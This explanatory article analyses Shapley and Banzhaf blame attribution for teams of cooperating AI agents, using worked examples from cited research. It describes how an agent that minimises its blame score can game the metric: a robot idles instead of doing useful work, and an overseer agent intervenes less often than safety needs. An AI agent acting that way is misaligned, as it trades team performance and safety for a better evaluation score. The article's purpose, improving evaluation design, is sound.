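# How Shapley and Banzhaf blame can misdirect cooperating AI agents

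## How is blame for a team's shortfall turned into numbers?

Blame attribution means giving each member of a group a number that represents its part in a bad or disappointing result. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act in the same environment, have taken many of their methods for doing this from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups divide what they jointly gain or lose.

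*Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) describes a city traffic network in which each agent runs the lights at one junction using local information. At one junction, a driver waits longer than the acceptable limit. The agent there may have scheduled its lights badly, or earlier mistakes by other agents may have already made the long wait unavoidable. A score for each agent would help the engineers decide whose behaviour to modify first, which matters when they cannot modify every agent's.

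Developers of language-model agents face the same difficulty. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 teams of such agents and tested automated ways of finding the agent responsible. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. These figures are for 2025 models and measure how often a method agreed with annotators about which agent or step was at fault. They don't measure how much blame each agent deserves when several contributed to the failure.

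If a developer retrains or replaces the agents with the highest blame scores, or adds a penalty for blame to their training, policies that bring low scores will tend to persist. The choice of blame formula therefore affects the agents' incentives, and the policies it favors are not guaranteed to serve the team.

### The decision problem and its shortfall

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gave the problem its present form. It studies how to score agents that act together over time so that the scores have desirable properties. It uses the multi-agent Markov decision process, a standard model of a team. At every step, the environment is in one of finitely many states, and each agent picks an action. The state and the joint action (the list of everyone's actions) determine the team's shared reward and the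 probabilities of the next state.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. In the model, policies are factorised, meaning that each agent draws its action independently given the state. The probability of a joint action is therefore the product of the probabilities of the agents' individual actions. Agents can coordinate through the state, which they all see, but they share no random signal outside it.

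The return J of a set of policies π is the expected discounted sum of the team's rewards:

J(π) = E[ R(s_1, a_1) + γ·R(s_2, a_2) + γ²·R(s_3, a_3) + … ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and the joint action at step t, R is the reward, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Because J is an expectation, blame here applies to the agents' policies rather than to a single outcome. For the traffic lights, it would concern the extra waiting that drivers can expect under the current policies. Triantafyllou calls this forward-looking responsibility. Tracing the causes of a particular jam is backward-looking and needs other tools.

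The shortfall Δ is the best achievable return minus the actual return:

Δ = (max over ρ of J(ρ)) − J(π)

where ρ ranges over all sets of policies that the team could have adopted. The 2021 paper calls this quantity the inefficiency of the system. To divide it, one needs to know what smaller groups could have achieved. For a set S of agents, a coalition in the language of game theory, the coalition shortfall is the amount by which the return would rise if the agents in S switched to their best joint response while everyone else carried on as before:

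Δ_S = (max over ρ_S of J(ρ_S, π_{−S})) − J(π)

The symbol π_{−S} stands for the actual policies of the agents outside S, so the members of S respond to what those agents do, however foolish, and not to what sensible agents would have done.

Three robots stand idle beside a crate. The team earns a reward of 1 if at least two of them lift and 0 otherwise, and lifting does not reduce the reward. The actual return is 0 and the best return is 1, so Δ = 1. A single robot that starts lifting achieves nothing while the other two stand still, so its coalition shortfall is 0. The shortfall is 1 for any pair and for all three together. If robot 1 had been lifting all along, robot 2 could have secured the reward by lifting too, so robot 2's coalition shortfall would be 1, even though its own behavior is the same in both cases.

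Computing these numbers requires finding Δ_S for every non-empty coalition, which means 15 coalitions for four agents and more than a million for twenty. Standard planning algorithms can find each Δ_S, because the coalition faces a single-agent decision problem when the policies of the agents outside the coalition are held fixed. In the four-agent test of Triantafyllou and colleagues, computing the Shapley value took about two seconds on a laptop. They name scaling to more agents and richer environments as one of the most important next steps.

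Coalition shortfalls measure what agents could have repaired, regardless of who broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with a collision at a crossing. One driver ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash. The other obeyed the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. Under their approach, the second driver deserves more blame. The researchers accept that a rule-based view would reverse this verdict, and they offer their measure as a complement to it.

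### The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index

A blame attribution method is a rule that turns the decision problem and the agents' policies into one non-negative blame score per agent. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both build the score from marginal contributions. Agent i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the extra repair that becomes possible when i joins it:

m_i(S) = Δ_{S∪{i}} − Δ_S

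Both methods then give agent i the blame

β_i = Σ w_S · m_i(S)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other agents, including the empty one. Only the weights differ. With n agents in the team, and |S| for the number of agents in S, they are:

Shapley value: w_S = |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Banzhaf index: w_S = 1 / 2^(n−1)

The Shapley weight of a set S is the probability that exactly the members of S come before agent i when all n agents join one at a time in a random order. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition, because the agents before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Agent i's Shapley score is therefore its average contribution over all orders. The Banzhaf index ignores order and gives the same weight to each of the 2^(n−1) sets the other agents can form, as if each of them joined independently with probability 1/2.

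The two formulas were developed for different purposes. Lloyd Shapley published his in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among those who produced them. The Banzhaf index goes back to Lionel Penrose in 1946 and is named after John Banzhaf, who used it in law reviews in the 1960s to attack weighted voting and to analyse the American Electoral College. In voting, a coalition is a group of yes votes, and a voter contributes to it when their vote turns defeat into victory. The index gives the probability that this happens if the others vote at random. These probabilities need not be shares of a total, and the formula doesn't require them to add up to one.

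For two agents, the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas coincide because both weights equal 1/2. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two automated cars approach a snowy junction from different directions, neither brakes, and they collide. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. The second would have failed with probability 0.6. Let the return be minus the probability of a crash. By braking alone, the first car could have cut that probability from 1 to 0.2, a coalition shortfall of 0.8, and the second could have cut it to 0.6, a coalition shortfall of 0.4. If both had braked, they would have crashed only if both slid, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the full shortfall is 0.88.

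When the first car is counted before the second, it contributes 0.8 and the second adds 0.08. In the reverse order, the second contributes 0.4 and the first adds 0.48. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The first car gets more blame because its better grip gave it more power to prevent the crash. Neither car is blamed for the remaining 0.12, which they could not have removed even together.

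Mu and Najib use what looks like the opposite convention, in which a coalition keeps its actual behaviour and the agents outside it do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. When the return is minus the probability of the bad outcome, both conventions give the same two scores. This is because adding an agent to the coalition that keeps its behaviour removes it from the group that does the repairing, and both sets of weights give a set of the other agents the same weight as its complement.

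With three agents, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index can differ. The calculation below is for robot 1 in the example of the idle robots, where any two could have repaired the loss of 1.

| Robots already in the coalition | Δ_S before robot 1 joins | Coalition shortfall after | Marginal contribution | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
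| robot 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| robot 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| robots 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Robot 1 makes a difference when exactly one other robot has joined before it, which can be either of the other two. Each of these two cases contributes 1/6 to its Shapley value, for a total of 1/3, and 1/4 to its Banzhaf index, for a total of 1/2. All three robots are in the same position, so the Shapley scores sum to 1, the size of the loss, while the Banzhaf scores sum to 1.5.

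### Properties one might want of a method

To compare methods, Triantafyllou and colleagues list properties that a good one should have, some taken from game theory and some their own. Efficiency means that the blame scores add up exactly to the shortfall. Validity is weaker and requires only that the scores never add up to more than the shortfall. A method without validity can over-blame, holding agents responsible for a loss that did not occur. Symmetry means that agents who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal blame. Invariance means that an agent who could not have reduced the shortfall in any coalition receives no blame.

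The last two properties concern how an agent's blame should change. Contribution monotonicity means that an agent's blame depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise. Performance monotonicity means that an agent's blame never rises when it switches to a policy with an equal or higher return while the others' policies stay fixed, so an agent that wants little blame has no reason to choose a policy with a lower return.

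The two monotonicity properties cover different comparisons. Contribution monotonicity compares an agent's blame in any two situations, even two unrelated decision problems, and takes its marginal contributions in each as given. Performance monotonicity compares one agent's blame under different policies it could use in the same problem. Changing the policy can change both the actual return J(π), from which every coalition shortfall is measured, and what the colleagues could achieve without that agent, so a better policy may raise some of the agent's own marginal contributions. Performance monotonicity also requires the agent to receive the same blame for any two policies that give the same return, because the rule then applies in both directions.

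Efficiency is on the list to ensure that the scores are informative. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a method that gives every agent a score of zero has all the other properties but is useless. The Shapley value has every property named here except performance monotonicity. The Banzhaf index has symmetry, invariance and contribution monotonicity, but it lacks performance monotonicity and, as seen in the three-robot example, efficiency and validity.

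### Why the Shapley value has no rival on its own terms

The usual case for the Shapley value rests on a theorem in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985), which proved that it is the only method with efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Young's proof does not need the additivity condition used in earlier derivations, which requires the scores for two problems combined to equal the sum of the scores for each and is hard to defend as a matter of fairness.

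The two cars show how three mild conditions can fully determine the division of blame. The first car contributes 0.8 when it joins first and 0.48 when it joins second. In another problem, two identical agents could each repair 0.8 alone and 1.28 together, so each of them also contributes 0.8 when first and 0.48 when second. Efficiency and symmetry require that these agents split the 1.28 equally, with 0.64 each. By contribution monotonicity, the first car must also receive 0.64, because it has the same marginal contributions. Efficiency then leaves 0.24 for the second car. These are the Shapley values. The same argument works for every two-agent problem, but larger teams need a longer proof.

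The trick uses only the part of contribution monotonicity that requires equal blame for equal contributions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) credits Young with stressing that this weaker condition is sufficient, and concludes that the Shapley value is the rule that reflects a player's merit, as measured by marginal contributions.

Young's theorem concerns cooperative games in general, so it does not automatically apply to teams of agents. Uniqueness can fail on a narrower class of games, where there are fewer comparisons to rule out a rival method. Coalition shortfalls form a narrower class because they start at 0 for the empty coalition and never fall as the coalition grows, since a newcomer can always keep its old policy. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a new proof that works on various subclasses of games, and Triantafyllou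 and colleagues use a later version of it to prove the theorem for their setting.

They also prove a converse, which justifies using small examples. For any assignment of numbers to coalitions that starts at 0 and never falls as agents join, some single-step decision problem has exactly those numbers as its coalition shortfalls. In that problem, every agent can choose action 0 or 1, and all of them choose 0. If only the members of a coalition S had chosen 1, the team would have earned the number assigned to S. The robots and their crate are a problem of this type, and so is the imaginary pair of identical agents.

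Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, so anyone who insists on all three must also accept the incentives it creates. Young recommended the value especially for applications in which the game changes, such as dividing costs. Blame attribution seems to be one of these, since every change of policy produces new coalition shortfalls. But contribution monotonicity governs only how an agent's blame responds to changes in its marginal contributions. It doesn't limit how the agent can change those contributions through its choice of policy, and a blame-averse agent can do so in ways that hurt the team.

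### What an agent may do to lower its score

Strategic manipulation means choosing one's own policy, identity or reports to receive less blame or more credit. In the main case, an agent chooses only its policy. The evaluator knows the decision problem and every agent's true policy, and applies a formula that the agents can anticipate. The agent then adopts a policy that brings it less blame. Since the agent conceals nothing and the evaluator makes no mistake, the formula is the cause if the team suffers.

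The agent also makes no attempt to incriminate anyone else. The evaluator works from the decision problem and the true policies, so there are no records to forge. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing fleets of machines, has to withstand participants who forge or delete records, and insiders with valid credentials who arrange for an innocent colleague's message to trigger a harmful command. Leaving out such attacks makes the main case narrower but more informative, because fraud cannot explain any bad incentive that remains. An agent can still shift blame onto colleagues unintentionally by changing its own behaviour, because every coalition shortfall depends on the actual policies.

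How much weight an agent gives to its blame score is a separate assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues infer the incentive by comparing the scores that different policies would bring, without training agents to minimise blame. Mu and Najib build the motive into their agents, which weigh expected reward against their own Shapley share of responsibility for a bad outcome. Their paper also gives a method for computing Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Such an agent will give up some reward for a large enough reduction in its responsibility. How it achieves that reduction depends on how the formula responds to its policy.

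## Why can helping the team raise an agent's Shapley blame?

Under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame after switching to a policy that gives the team a higher return. Triantafyllou and colleagues provide a small game in which this happens. Two agents act once, each choosing action 0, 1 or 2, and the team receives a single reward. The game's main purpose in their paper is to prove a broader impossibility result, but its Shapley scores take only a few lines to compute. The rewards are:

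| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If either agent plays 1, the reward is 0.9 whatever the other does. If neither plays 1, the agents earn the full reward of 2 when at least one of them plays 2, and nothing when both play 0.

Agent 2 plays 0 throughout, and agent 1 starts by playing 0 as well. The return is 0 and the best achievable return is 2, so the shortfall is 2. Either agent could eliminate it alone by switching to action 2. Agent 1 therefore contributes 2 if it joins the coalition first and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley blame is the average, 1. Agent 2's blame is also 1 by the same reasoning.

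Now agent 1 switches to action 1. The return rises to 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. Agent 1 could still eliminate the whole shortfall by playing action 2, but agent 2 can no longer reduce it, because the return stays at 0.9 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 contributes 1.1 in both orders, so its blame is 1.1 and agent 2's is 0.

| Agent 1's action | Return | Shortfall | Δ_S for agent 1 alone | Δ_S for agent 2 alone | Blame of agent 1 | Blame of agent 2 |
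|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 improved the result, reducing the shortfall by 0.9, but agent 2's blame fell by 1 even though its policy did not change. Shapley scores must add up to the shortfall, so agent 1's blame rose by 0.1. Its share of the shortfall grew from half to all.

If another reward r replaced the 0.9 in the table, agent 1's blame after the switch would be 2 − r, which is more than 1 whenever r is less than 1. With r = 0.01, the team would gain almost nothing and agent 1's blame would nearly double, from 1 to 1.99.

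This game shows that blame can rise when performance improves, which is enough to violate performance monotonicity. But in the last row of the table, action 2 gives the team its best return and leaves agent 1 with no blame, so an agent that was free to choose and knew the rewards would play 2. The game therefore doesn't show that an agent with the lowest possible blame would hold the team back. Showing that would require a case in which the policy with the least blame doesn't have the highest return.

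### What an agent maximises when it minimises its blame

The general reason for the failure follows from the definition of the score. The argument is derived here and does not come from the paper. Write B_S for the return after the agents in S have switched to their best joint response:

B_S = max over ρ_S of J(ρ_S, π_{−S})

The coalition shortfall Δ_S is B_S − J(π). When two coalition shortfalls are subtracted from each other, the actual return J(π) cancels, so agent i's marginal contribution to S is B_{S∪{i}} − B_S. Its blame is therefore a difference between two sums:

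β_i = Σ w_S · B_{S∪{i}} − Σ w_S · B_S

Both sums run over the sets S of agents other than i, including the empty set.

In the first sum, agent i is always in the coalition, so its actual policy has been replaced by a best response. Whatever agent i really does, this sum stays the same. In the second sum, agent i is always outside the coalition and keeps its actual policy. This is the only part of its blame that it can influence, and the sum has a minus sign in front of it. To minimise its blame, agent i must maximise

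U_i = Σ w_S · B_S

The Shapley weights add up to 1, so U_i is a weighted average of returns. Each return is what the team would get if best responders replaced the teammates in S while agent i and the remaining teammates kept their actual policies. Under these weights, all numbers of replaced teammates from 0 to n − 1 are equally likely, and so are all sets of teammates of the same size. The actual team, where S is empty, therefore has a weight of only 1/n, as does the team in which best responders replace everyone except agent i.

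An agent that minimises its Shapley blame therefore has a reason to choose actions that would earn a higher return with ideal teammates, even if its real teammates are far from ideal. Those actions may earn a lower return with the real team.

With two agents, Shapley blame has only two terms, each with weight 1/2. Agent 1's blame is a constant minus the average of its actual return and the return it would get with an ideal partner. In the game above, the constant is 2, since agent 1 can secure a return of 2 with or without agent 2's help. If agent 1 plays 0, it gets 0 with its actual partner and would get 2 with an ideal one, so the average is 1 and its blame is 2 − 1 = 1. If it plays 1, it gets 0.9 with either partner, so its blame is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. Switching from 0 to 1 raises the return by 0.9 with the actual partner but lowers it by 1.1 with an ideal one, and both changes count equally,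 so agent 1's blame rises.

### A robot that lowers its blame by doing nothing

In this example, the policy with the least blame is also the worst for the team. Robot 1 can either carry boxes, which earns the team 6, or wait beside a heavy pallet. Moving the pallet earns 14 but needs both robots there. Robot 2 stays parked, so waiting earns nothing.

| Robot 1's policy | Return with the parked robot | Return with an ideal partner | Blame of robot 1 | Blame of robot 2 |
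|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait by the pallet | 0 | 14 | 3 | 11 |

If robot 1 carries boxes, the shortfall is 14 − 6 = 8. Neither robot can repair any of it alone, since the pallet needs both, so each gets half the blame, which is 4. If robot 1 waits, the shortfall is 14. Robot 2 could repair all of it alone by coming to the pallet, while robot 1 alone could repair only 6 by going back to the boxes. Robot 1's blame is the average of the 6 it could repair alone and the 0 left to repair once robot 2 has come to the pallet, which is 3.

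Robot 1 gives up useful work, which reduces its own blame from 4 to 3 and raises robot 2's from 4 to 11. It does this without hiding anything or tampering with a record. The evaluator correctly identifies robot 2 as the agent with the greater power to improve the outcome, but robot 2 has that power only because robot 1 chose to wait for it.

Waiting lowers robot 1's blame whenever the pallet is worth more than 12, twice the value of the boxes. In larger teams, the threshold can be much lower. Suppose there are ten robots and the pallet is worth 7. Only robot 1 can steer it, but any one of the nine parked robots could help move it. If robot 1 carries boxes, U_1 is 6. If it waits, the return is 0 with the actual team, which has weight 1/10, and 7 with every other set of replacements. Waiting therefore raises U_1 to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and lowers robot 1's blame from 0.9 to 0.6. But the team loses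 a certain return of 6 while robot 1 waits for help with a pallet worth only 1 more, because the other robots stay parked.

The term for the actual team has weight 1/n, but other terms can have the same value. If eight of the ten robots could never do anything useful, replacing them would change nothing. Robot 1's blame would then be the same as in the two-robot case, with half the weight on the outcome it actually produces. That weight therefore depends on how many teammates could make a difference, not on team size alone.

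The same rearrangement works for the Banzhaf index, because its formula differs only in the weights. The actual team has weight 1/2^(n−1), which is 1/8 for four agents, compared with 1/4 under the Shapley value. Each teammate has a one-in-two chance of being replaced under both measures. These chances are independent under the Banzhaf index, so all teammates keep their actual policies less often than under the Shapley value.

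### When the two goals agree

The conflict does not arise in every team. If an agent's best policy closes the whole shortfall, that policy also minimises the agent's Shapley blame, because the scores are never negative and must add up to zero when no shortfall is left. This is why action 2 is safe for agent 1 in the first game. The lowest-blame policy can be worse for the team only if some shortfall remains after the agent has done its best, as with the parked robot.

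There is also no conflict if the return is a sum of separate parts, each depending on one agent's policy alone, as when two robots carry boxes in separate rooms. Replacing teammates then adds the same amount to the return whatever agent i does, and the agent's blame is the gap between the best value of its own part and the actual value. The conflict can arise when the value of one agent's policy depends on what its teammates do, which is also when the evaluator most needs a method for dividing a joint loss.

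A developer who is about to retrain the parked robot could defend the incentive to play for ideal teammates, since the team might do better if the robot's colleague left room for cooperation instead of settling into carrying boxes. By the formula for U_i, the Shapley objective is exactly the team's expected return if a uniformly random number of teammates are about to become best responders. A developer who expects something close to this may be content with the incentive. But these best responders would have to coordinate perfectly with each other and adapt perfectly to agent i's policy, which is a lot to ask of retrained agents. For a team whose members will keep their current policies, the right weight on the actual return is 1.

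### An agent that can override another

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a gridworld, a simulated board on which two agents control one figure as it moves from cell to cell. Agent A1 chooses left, right, up or down. At the same moment, agent A2 decides whether to intervene. If A2 intervenes, the figure makes the move an optimal policy would have chosen, but the intervention reduces the team's reward.

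The board has 64 cells, the goal is worth +1, and the discount factor is 0.99. Blank cells and starting cells have a reward of −0.01, cells marked F have −0.02, and cells marked H have −0.5. Each intervention subtracts 0.05 from the reward. It therefore makes sense for A2 to intervene when A1 is likely enough to enter an H cell, but not just to avoid an F cell.

With probability α, which the researchers set to 0.4, A1 takes the action of an optimal policy. Otherwise it follows a personal policy, which mixes an optimal policy with one that treats F and H cells as blank. The researchers trained A2 to maximise the return using a model of A1 that had the right personal policy but could have the wrong value of α, which they call α′. A2 overestimates A1's reliability if α′ is too high and underestimates it if α′ is too low.

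When α′ equals α, A2's policy is a best response to the real A1, meaning that no other policy for A2 would give a higher return. A performance-monotonic method must therefore give A2 its lowest blame there. Under the Shapley value, however, A2's blame was not lowest when A2's model of A1 was right. The Banzhaf index gave the same scores, as it always does with two agents. Three other methods met the requirement. The first blames each agent for the loss that it could have repaired alone. The second, max-efficient rationality, assigns as much total blame as it can without blaming any group for more than that group could have repaired, and here it gave A2 the same scores as the first. The third, average participation, is the researchers' own proposal.

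A method that fails the test lacks performance monotonicity, but one that passes may still violate it for other policies or in other problems. Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove performance monotonicity for the method that blames each agent for what it could have repaired alone. Under this method, an agent's blame is the best return it could have achieved with its actual teammates, minus the actual return. That best return does not depend on the agent's own policy, so if the agent changes its policy and the actual return rises, its blame always falls.

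The test compared scores after training, and A2 was never trained to reduce its blame. It therefore shows the direction of the incentive for one board and one value of α, but not how strongly a learning agent would respond to it. The direction of the error follows from the formula for U_i. Half of A2's objective is the return with the real A1, and half is the return with an ideal A1. An ideal A1 never needs correcting, so every intervention lowers that return by 0.05 with no benefit. A2 can therefore reduce its blame by intervening less often than the team needs.

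A single step on the board shows the size of the effect, if we ignore what happens afterwards. Suppose the figure is next to an H cell, and A1 has a 15% chance of moving into it and otherwise moves to a blank cell. The expected reward is 0.15 × (−0.5) + 0.85 × (−0.01) = −0.0835 without an intervention and −0.01 − 0.05 = −0.06 with one.

| A2's choice | Return with the actual A1 | Return with an ideal A1 | Blame of A2 |
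|---|---|---|---|
| Don't intervene | −0.0835 | −0.01 | 0.01175 |
| Intervene | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.025 |

By intervening, A2 improves the return by 0.0235 but more than doubles its own blame. The only remaining loss is the intervention's 0.05 cost. A1 can't remove this cost alone, because A2 would intervene anyway, and A2 can't remove it alone without exposing the team to A1's mistakes. Because removing the cost requires both agents to change, the Shapley value divides it equally, and A2 gets half the blame for a precaution that it was right to take.

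In this one-step calculation, intervening helps the team if the chance of entering the H cell is above about 10%, but it lowers A2's blame only if that chance is above about 20%. Between these values, an A2 trying to minimise its blame would let A1 take the risk. These thresholds would not carry over exactly to the real board, where an intervention can also change where the figure goes next. But the second half of A2's objective always favours leaving A1 alone.

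### Does Young's monotonicity already give good incentives?

These examples might surprise readers of the literature on the Shapley value. The Shapley value satisfies Young's strong monotonicity, here called contribution monotonicity, which seems to imply that an agent should never lose by helping. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* describes this property as ensuring that "individuals have an incentive to work towards a common goal", then studies the incentives of groups and treats those of individuals as settled.

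The claim is right for a common type of problem, in which a player who works harder raises the worth of every coalition it belongs to and leaves the worth of all other coalitions unchanged. All its marginal contributions then rise, so by contribution monotonicity its payoff can't fall. It is natural to assume that other coalitions are unaffected when absent players are simply removed, as in some ways of assigning Shapley credit to language-model agents, because a player's effort can't affect a coalition it isn't in.

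With coalition shortfalls, by contrast, an agent outside the coalition is still part of the team and follows its actual policy, so its policy affects what the coalition can achieve without it. Changing agent i's policy therefore changes B_S but does not change B_{S∪{i}}. A better policy raises the actual return, B_∅, which lowers the agent's contribution when it joins first. But the same policy can lower B_S for other sets, which raises the agent's contribution when it joins later.

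In the two-agent game, if agent 1 plays 0, it contributes 2 when first and 0 when second. If it plays 1, it contributes 1.1 in both positions, so one contribution falls and the other rises. Contribution monotonicity applies only when all of an agent's marginal contributions change in the same direction or stay the same, so it doesn't limit agent 1's blame here. It does apply to agent 2, whose contribution when first falls from 2 to 0 while its contribution when second stays at 0. Agent 2's blame falls, consistent with this property.

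*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* also discusses coalitional monotonicity, which Martin Shubik considered essential in 1962 for preventing what he called "corporate idiocy" in the division of costs. This property requires that if one coalition's worth rises and every other coalition's stays the same, no member of that coalition receives less. The Shapley value has this property too. For blame, this means that if one coalition's shortfall shrinks and all the others stay the same, no member of that coalition can receive more blame.

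But when one agent changes its policy, it rarely affects just one coalition. If the change raises the return by d, the shortfall of every coalition that contains the agent falls by exactly d. In a team of four, that is 8 of the 15 non-empty coalitions. The shortfalls of coalitions without the agent may also change, by amounts that depend on how the new policy combines with those coalitions' best responses.

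The two-agent game shows the two effects separately. When agent 1 switches from 0 to 1, the return rises by 0.9, so the shortfalls of agent 1 alone and of the pair both fall by 0.9. This lowers agent 1's blame by 0.9, as one would hope. But the switch also lowers the shortfall of agent 2 alone from 2 to 0. Agent 1 therefore adds 2 more to the shortfall when it joins after agent 2, which raises its blame by half that amount, or 1. The net change is +0.1. Both steps respect coalitional monotonicity, because agent 1 is not in the coalition whose shortfall falls in the second step.

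Mu and Najib claim a similar property, which they call consistency, for their Shapley-based measure of responsibility. An agent's share does not decrease when its influence increases. This property concerns influence, not performance, and an agent can gain influence while performing better, as agent 1 does when it deprives agent 2 of the power to repair the loss. Agents in their model weigh responsibility against reward, so the responsibility term can give them a reason to rely on their partners as if those partners were better than they are.

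Under a stronger condition, Young's property does guarantee that an agent's blame cannot rise. The condition is that the new policy gives at least as high a return as the old one for every set of teammates that best responders might replace. All the agent's marginal contributions then fall or stay the same. Braking by the first car on the snowy road meets this condition because it makes a crash less likely whether or not the other car brakes. It reduces the first car's Shapley blame from 0.64 to 0.

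## Why can the Banzhaf index assign more blame than there was loss?

The Banzhaf weights for any one agent add up to 1, just as the Shapley weights do. Each agent's score is therefore a weighted average of its marginal contributions, and no single agent can receive more blame than the whole shortfall. But the Banzhaf formula doesn't require the agents' scores to add up to the shortfall, so their total can exceed it.

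The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index weight coalitions very differently. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such indices, plots both sets of weights for eight players. Each player can join a coalition of zero to seven others. The Shapley value gives each of these eight sizes the same total weight, 1/8. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, and 70 of the 128 possible coalitions contain three or four others, so those two sizes carry 55% of the weight. Joining first and joining last together carry less than 2%, compared with 25% under the Shapley value.

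To see what this does to the total, add up all the agents' scores and collect the terms that contain the same coalition shortfall. For a coalition T, Δ_T enters with a plus sign once for each member, as the result of that member's joining, and with a minus sign once for each outsider, as the starting point from which the outsider joins. Under the Shapley value, the weights make these terms cancel for every coalition except the full team, which leaves exactly Δ. Under the Banzhaf index, all the weights are equal, so what remains depends on whether T has more members or more outsiders:

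Σ β_i = Σ (2|T| − n) / 2^(n−1) · Δ_T

where the second sum runs over all coalitions T. Coalitions with more than half the agents raise the total, and smaller ones lower it. For the three idle robots, each pair has a coefficient of 1/4 and the full team has 3/4, which gives the total of 1.5. The index over-blames when large coalitions could repair much more than small ones.

*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) characterises the Banzhaf index with properties like those that single out the Shapley value, but replaces efficiency with one called Total Power. This property requires the scores to add up to the sum of all marginal contributions divided by 2^(n−1), which need not equal the loss.

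Another substitute is 2-efficiency, which means that if two agents merge and act as one, the merged agent's score equals the sum of their separate scores. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the Banzhaf index is the only method with this property among those that average marginal contributions with fixed probabilities. The other agents' scores can still change. If robots 2 and 3 merge, the pair can lift the crate without robot 1. The pair's score is 1, the sum of their earlier scores of 0.5 each. But robot 1 is now unnecessary, so its score drops from 0.5 to 0 and the total drops from 1.5 to 1.

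### How the total grows with the team

Suppose n agents are interchangeable and m of them must change their policies to repair the loss, with fewer achieving nothing. An agent makes a difference only if exactly m − 1 of the other n − 1 agents are already in the coalition. There are C(n−1, m−1) such sets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and each has weight 1/2^(n−1). With n agents in the same position, the total is

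Σ β_i = n · C(n−1, m−1) / 2^(n−1) · Δ

The total is largest when m is about half of n. The table gives the scores when a bare majority is needed, as multiples of the shortfall.

| Agents | Agents needed | Banzhaf blame of each | Total Banzhaf blame | √(2n/π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.246 | 2.71 | 2.65 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.080 | 8.04 | 8.02 |

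The last column is an approximation for large n. If each of the other agents joins on a coin toss, the number that join is usually within a few multiples of √n of half, so the chance of any particular number near half shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Multiplying that chance by n agents gives a total that grows in proportion to √n. The Shapley value would give each of the 101 agents 1/101 of the loss, or about 0.01, an eighth of its Banzhaf score.

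No arrangement of 101 agents produces a higher total. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that the sum of the voters' chances of being decisive is largest under majority rule, where it is close to √(2n/π) for large n. The proof covers votes with an odd number n of voters in which an extra yes never hurts. The formula for the total extends the bound to losses that coalitions can repair in part. Every coalition shortfall lies between 0 and Δ, so the total is greatest when coalitions with positive coefficients could repair everything and those with negative coefficients could repair nothing, which is the majority case.

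The total blame falls quickly as the number of agents needed to repair the loss (m) moves away from half the team. With 101 agents, the total exceeds the loss only if m is from 41 to 61. If m is 34, about a third of the team, the total is 2.3% of the loss. When any single agent could have repaired the loss (m = 1), or when all n agents had to change (m = n), the total is n/2^(n−1) times the loss. This factor is 0.75 for three agents and about 0.02 for ten.

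Adding bystanders doesn't correct this. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) calls the gap between the sum of the scores and the amount to be divided, spread over the players, an efficiency defect. It calculates the defect for games in which a particular group of *a* players must all take part and nobody else matters. The result implies that the scores add up to *a*/2^(*a*−1) times the loss, however many bystanders there are. The total blame therefore equals the loss when one or two agents are necessary, and falls short of it when three or more are.

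### Four agents on a graph

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods on a task in which agents may need to coordinate before any of them can improve the result. Four agents travel from a start node to an end node through eight others, arranged in an upper and a lower row. At each step, every agent chooses action 0 to move to the upper row or action 1 to move to the lower row. At each of the first four steps, the team earns +1 if it satisfies a formation constraint and −1 if it doesn't. The reward at the fifth and last step is 0.

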